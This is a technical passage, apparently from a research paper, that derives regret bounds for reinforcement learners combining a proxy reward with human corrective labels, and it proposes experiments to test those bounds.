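**From π_c to π̂.** Both policies obey the labels, so they use only allowed pairs, where the proxy is off by at most η_L per step. Each policy's proxy value is therefore within η_L/(1 − γ) of its true value, and

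J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) − η_L/(1 − γ) ≥ J̃(π_c) − η_L/(1 − γ) ≥ J(π_c) − 2η_L/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because π_c obeys every label, so the learner could have chosen it. Adding the two losses gives the bound.

In the lorry example, the label "wait" removes the only pair where the proxy is wrong. This reduces the reward error from η = 2 to η_L = 0, and κ is 0 because the label is correct. The bound is therefore 0, compared with 40 for the proxy alone at γ = 0.9. But η_L is a maximum, so a single unlabelled state where the car can force someone to brake would raise it to 2.

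The bound for the proxy alone is 2η/(1 − γ), so labels improve it when κ + 2η_L is below 2η. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the proxy-only bound is 10. If labels reduce the reward error to η_L = 0.1, the bound falls to 5 when κ = 0.3 but rises to 12 when κ = 1.

This comparison of bounds doesn't show which policy is better. Suppose the agent chooses between a and b at each of 10 steps. The true rewards are 1 for a and 0.8 for b, the proxy gives 1.5 and 0.8, and the labeller marks b. The label lowers the bound from 10 to 2. But an agent using only the proxy would choose a and lose nothing, while one that follows the label would lose 0.2 at every step, or 2 in total.

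### Labels as restrictions

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) proves a related result for a supervisor who can only press an emergency stop. If some policy never triggers a stop, the policies that avoid stops are exactly those of a restricted environment in which each state allows only certain actions. The restriction also excludes actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to states where a stop is unavoidable.

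They measure how informative the supervisor is by the largest difference in true value between two policies that both avoid stops. The same measure works for labels. If all policies that obey the labels have true values within Δ of each other, π̂ loses at most κ/(1 − γ) + Δ, however bad the proxy is.

When Δ is large, the learner needs another basis for choosing. In one of Pronovost and colleagues' tests, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, which learns only to avoid interventions, kept the lander away from the ground altogether. Their method also penalises departures from an earlier policy π_0, and it learned to land. They prove that, as this penalty shrinks, it has the same effect as using log π_0(a|s) as the reward in the restricted environment, plus a bonus for varied actions. The guarantee above uses the proxy reward in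 place of log π_0.

A correction can usefully restrict the learner even if it doesn't name the best action, because the learner can rule out only the action that the labeller rejected. If the marked action is better, the rejected one can't be the best, so a best action always remains available. The κ term then disappears, and the bound is twice the reward error over all remaining pairs, divided by 1 − γ. But the proxy has to be right about more actions. In an Atari game with 18 actions, this weaker rule leaves 17 in each labelled state instead of one.

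### A correct label can leave the value of a state wrong

In the earlier example with states s0 and s1, treating the label as a rule made the agent stop in s0, as it should. Now raise the proxy reward of the labelled action b from 0.8 to 1.5, and leave everything else as it was:

| Learner | Proxy value of "go" in s0 | Choices | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | go, a | 0.45 | 0.55 |
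| Obeys the label b | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | go, b | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best policy | – | stop | 1 | 0 |

The label is still right, since b is the better action in s1. But the proxy overrates b by 0.5, which makes s1 look better than stopping. The correction fixes the action in s1 but leaves the state's value wrong. In the bound, κ is 0 and η_L is 0.5.

A second label, "stop" in s0, would fix this example. In a larger environment, the inflated value can also affect the agent's choices in states further away. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 still adds 0.17 to the value of a path that starts ten steps earlier. The labeller might have to correct the agent at every point where such a path looks better than the right one.

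Q-OIL's bonus for human actions can similarly leak to earlier states. When Teegavarapu and colleagues removed the second network that normally prevents this, success fell as they increased the bonus. With the network, success stayed stable as the bonus varied by a factor of 50. The second network would not help in s0, because the proxy reward itself inflates the value there.

### Replacing strict rules with a penalty

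Strict rules can do serious damage when labels conflict. Suppose a robot can grasp an object from the left or the right and stands midway between the two positions. A grasp earns 1, and reaching either position takes one step, so with γ = 0.9 the midpoint is worth 0.9. The labeller marks "move left" at the midpoint. On another day, they prefer the right-hand grasp and mark "go back" in the left position. Following the first label once loses nothing, and following the second once loses only 0.19, but a robot that always follows both moves back and forth forever and earns nothing.

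Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human corrections often differed from what the fully trained robot did in the same state. They attribute this mainly to differences in strategy, such as grasping from the other side.

A gentler learner subtracts a penalty w from the reward whenever the agent departs from a label. It maximises J̃(π) − w · D(π), where D(π) is the expected discounted number of departures. Suppose designers know η and η_L and set w = η − η_L. The proxy is off by at most η_L on allowed steps and by at most η on departures, so for every policy

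|J̃(π) − J(π)| ≤ η_L/(1 − γ) + w · D(π)

For the learned policy, the penalty cancels the last term. For any other policy π, it counts that term a second time, which gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2η_L/(1 − γ) + 2w · D(π)

The policy π_c never departs from a label, so comparing π̂ with π_c gives the same guarantee as for strict rules. Comparing π̂ directly with the best policy gives another:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2η_L/(1 − γ) + 2(η − η_L) · D(π*)

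D(π*) is the average number of times per run, after discounting, that the best policy disobeys a label. It is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the penalty's bound is never worse than the bound for the proxy alone, and it can be far better than both earlier bounds. For example, if γ = 0.9, η = 0.5, η_L = 0.05, κ = 2 and D(π*) = 0.5, the bound is 10 for the proxy alone, 21 for strict rules and 1.45 for the penalty.

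This is one set of conditions under which the two signals provably complement each other, meaning the combined bound is lower than either bound alone. The proxy must be nearly right wherever the labels leave a choice, and the best policy must rarely run into a wrong label. Designers must also know how large the proxy's errors are, because the guarantee fails if w is too small, and wrong labels do more harm if it is too large.

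The penalty is part of the reward, unlike ICoPro's margin loss, so Bellman updates pass the reduced value back to earlier states. In the original s0/s1 example, η is 1.5 and η_L is 0.2, so w is 1.3. This lowers the value of a from 2 to 0.7, below the 0.8 for b, and the agent correctly stops in s0.

### From exact solutions to training

Both guarantees assume that the learner finds the best policy for its objective. If it falls short by ε_opt, the bound grows by ε_opt. When the learner stores its values in a table, the usual theorems about learning from samples apply, because an environment with extra restrictions or penalties is still an ordinary environment. But the agent must try the labelled actions to learn how much reward they lead to, and ICoPro never returns to a labelled state to do this.

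No existing theorem bounds ε_opt for a neural network of practical size. The network also has to extend each label to similar states, because a car rarely meets exactly the same traffic twice. Every wrong extension acts like a wrong label and can raise κ. Zhu and colleagues set out conditions under which the proxy and the expert group situations in the same way, and these conditions would justify extending a label to a whole group. They also warn against simply pooling the proxy and expert data, because the proxy data are so much more plentiful that the result would stay close to the proxy policy.

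### How many labels, and in which states?

Because η_L is a maximum, the labels have to cover every kind of situation in which the proxy is badly wrong. Suppose there are 20 such kinds, each appears in 1% of the segments under review, and the labeller always corrects the mistake. Reviewing about 600 random segments then gives a 95% chance of covering all 20. If each kind appears in only 0.01% of segments, the same chance requires about 60,000 segments, whereas ICoPro's driving runs used 1,500 labels.

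A learner could need far fewer labels if it chose its questions well. Jiang and colleagues draw segments uniformly and suggest selecting them more cleverly. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves how much choosing well can reduce the number of queries under strong assumptions. The value of following the expert from any state must be a weighted sum of d known features, and the agent must be able to return to the state it has just left.

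Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It picks the most optimistic weights that fit all the expert's answers so far.
2. In each state, it looks for an action whose reward and next state are consistent with those weights.
3. If no action is consistent, it asks the expert what to do there. The answer gives an equation that the current weights violate, so the algorithm picks new ones.
4. If it completes enough runs without finding an inconsistency, it stops.

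With exact measurements, each answer provides an independent equation, and there can be at most d + 1 of these, so the number of questions doesn't depend on the length of a run. Amortila and colleagues also prove that any learner with a reasonable amount of practice needs at least about √d questions in the worst case. However, their bound on the number of practice steps grows with the fifth power of the run length.

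This result doesn't carry over to a proxy reward, because it guarantees only that the learner scores at least as well as the expert under the reward the learner observes. In the lorry example, an expert who waits scores 8.1 under the proxy and an agent that cuts in scores 9, so the agent would satisfy the guarantee while making the mistake.

Sampling from the learner's own behaviour is a simpler approach. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), the learner runs its current policy, picks one of the states it visits and asks the expert for the right action there. The paper proves that this needs fewer labels than behaviour cloning if the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss. The earlier bounds suggest that if a run lasts 100 steps and a mistake adds at most 5 to the total loss, behaviour cloning needs roughly 20 times as many labelled states for the same guarantee,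 ignoring constants. However, both methods aim only to match the expert.

A complete theorem should also identify when further feedback stops helping. In the bound that Shi and colleagues proved for comparisons, extra sources make little difference once the part due to random noise falls below ω, the limit on persistent errors. No comparable result exists for corrective actions.

### Labels that go stale

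The labels come from states that earlier versions of the agent visited. As the agent improves, it reaches new states, where nobody has checked the proxy. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their limit ω holds for every sequence of policies the learner might try. The equivalent assumption for corrections would limit κ and η_L over every state that training could reach, which is much harder to justify than a limit over the states seen so far.

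Designers can instead test the finished policy. Suppose they draw 500 states independently, in proportion to how often the policy visits them, with later visits discounted. A reviewer checks the policy's action in each state and finds none that needs correcting. If the error rate were 0.6%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%. Five errors in the sample would raise this limit to about 2.1%.

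The result also bounds the true loss, because the suboptimality gap is the discounted sum of what each action loses compared with the best one. At γ = 0.9, an error rate of 0.6% means 0.06 errors per run after discounting. If each error loses at most 2, the gap is at most 0.12, however bad the proxy is. This assumes the reviewer notices every error. If they notice each one with 80% probability, the limit on the error rate rises to 0.75%.

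The test covers only the distribution that the states came from. Suppose the agent always makes a mistake at a bridge, but spends only 0.1% of its time there. A sample of 500 states has a 61% chance of including none from the bridge. If further training raises the bridge's share to 5%, the error rate rises to at least 5%, even though the labels and the reviewer haven't changed. Designers therefore need a fresh sample after each round of training, and it must not include labels that the learner trained on.

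The labeller may also change. The guarantees treat π^L as fixed, but the timing of human corrections can be inconsistent. *GAINS* addresses this by having the learner estimate a distribution of returns for each action instead of an average, without modelling the delay. That may make training more robust, but a theorem would still need to bound how much the labeller can vary.

### Which quantities can designers measure?

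| Quantity | How to estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from labels, D(π̂) | Count them in recorded runs | Few runs return to exactly the same state |
| Labeller shortfall, κ | Compare labelled actions with a strong reference policy | Needs the true reward and a reference close to optimal |
| Average reward error | Have evaluators score random steps | They must use the same scale as the proxy |
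| Largest reward error, η or η_L | No sample can establish it | One rare state can determine it |
| Disobedience of the best policy, D(π*) | Only in a simulator with a known true reward | Nobody knows the best policy in a real task |

Teegavarapu and colleagues show how to estimate the shortfall in simulation. They trained a reference policy for each task, used its value estimates in place of Q*, and compared every human correction with the best action according to those estimates. Corrections fell further short than human demonstrations did. This may mean designers can't estimate κ from how well a person performs the whole task.

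The largest reward error matters less if the proxy only errs in one direction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy overly optimistic if it never gives less than the true reward. In that case J̃(π_c) is at least J(π_c), and the second half of the proof needs to correct only the value of π̂. For the learner that obeys every label, the guarantee becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ κ/(1 − γ) + [ J̃(π̂) − J(π̂) ]

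The last term is the amount by which the proxy overrates the learned policy's behaviour. In the altered s0/s1 example, it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the actual loss is 0.1. Evaluators can estimate this term from the finished policy without knowing anything about the best one. If the overrating per step lies between 0 and 1, about 150 scored steps give an upper limit on its average that is accurate to 0.1 with 95% confidence. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 per step becomes an error of 1 in the bound. Reducing the error in the bound to 0.1 would take about 15,000 scored steps.

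The optimism assumption excludes some proxies, however. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' insulin task, for example, the proxy penalises the cost of treatment, so it underrates the policies that are best for patients.

### An experiment that would test the theory

ICoPro's Atari tests couldn't show whether the corrections and the proxy reward are wrong in different places, because the labellers had trained on the same reward that served as the proxy. A better experiment would control where each signal is wrong and score the learned policy by a true reward that neither the learner nor the labeller had trained on.

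A small simulated world would be a good start. Suppose it has 50 equally common situations with two actions each, and the wrong action costs 1. The experimenters make two flawed copies of the true reward, each of which favours the wrong action in 10 situations. One copy is the proxy, and the other trains the labeller. The experimenters then vary how many situations the two sets of errors have in common, while keeping both error rates at 20%:

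| Situations where both are wrong | Situations where they disagree | Loss if the learner tosses a coin | Loss if it settles every disagreement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 (typical if errors are independent) | 16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Using either signal alone also loses 0.20. Combining signals that err in different places can therefore help, but only if the learner settles disagreements between them better than chance. The experiment should report how often the learner settles them correctly, as well as the final score.

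The theory also predicts when a single imitation weight will succeed. Suppose the proxy prefers the wrong action by 0.5 where it is wrong and the right action by 2 where it is right. Any weight between 0.5 and 2 then leads to the right action whenever the two signals disagree. If the experimenters swap the two numbers, a weight in that range leads to the wrong action in every disagreement. With no shared errors, the loss would then be 0.40, twice the loss from either signal alone. If ICoPro did equally well in both versions, something other than the balance of weights would have to explain its performance.

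Further versions could test other parts of the theory:

- **Inflated values:** the labels are correct, but the proxy overrates the labelled action, as in the altered s0/s1 example. The learner should then make mistakes in earlier states until the labeller corrects those too.
- **A redundant labeller:** the labeller trains on the proxy for longer than the learner does. Its labels should speed up learning without reducing the final loss under the true reward. Pronovost and colleagues ran a similar check with an earlier policy that had learned only from the supervisor's stops. It succeeded nearly half the time, and their method hardly changed that.
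- **Weaker labelling:** the labeller corrects an action only if it loses more than a threshold B, reacts late, or misses some errors at random. Pronovost and colleagues varied all three. If the labeller reliably corrects everything above B, a policy that needs no corrections loses at most B/(1 − γ).

Each version should compare the proxy alone, the labels alone, strict rules, the penalty and ICoPro, with equal budgets for labels and steps. Each condition should also have many runs. If losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a difference of 0.06 with 80% probability takes about 44 runs per condition. Jiang and colleagues used five for their main comparisons.

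The next step would be to test larger tasks that already have both a proxy and a true reward. Of the four that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, two suit ICoPro directly because they have few actions. The tomato-watering task has four actions and runs of 100 steps, and the pandemic task has three actions and runs of 192 steps. Traffic control and insulin dosing have continuous actions, which the experimenters would first have to reduce to a finite set.

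Tests with real people should come last, since they are slow and expensive, but the choice of simulated labeller affects which methods look good. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they worked with real people, then ranked them again with each of several simulated people. The two rankings matched exactly when the simulated person intervened after too little progress, and less well when the simulated person reacted to single bad actions or intervened at random. The real people in this study took control during the task, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with labellers who review recordings.
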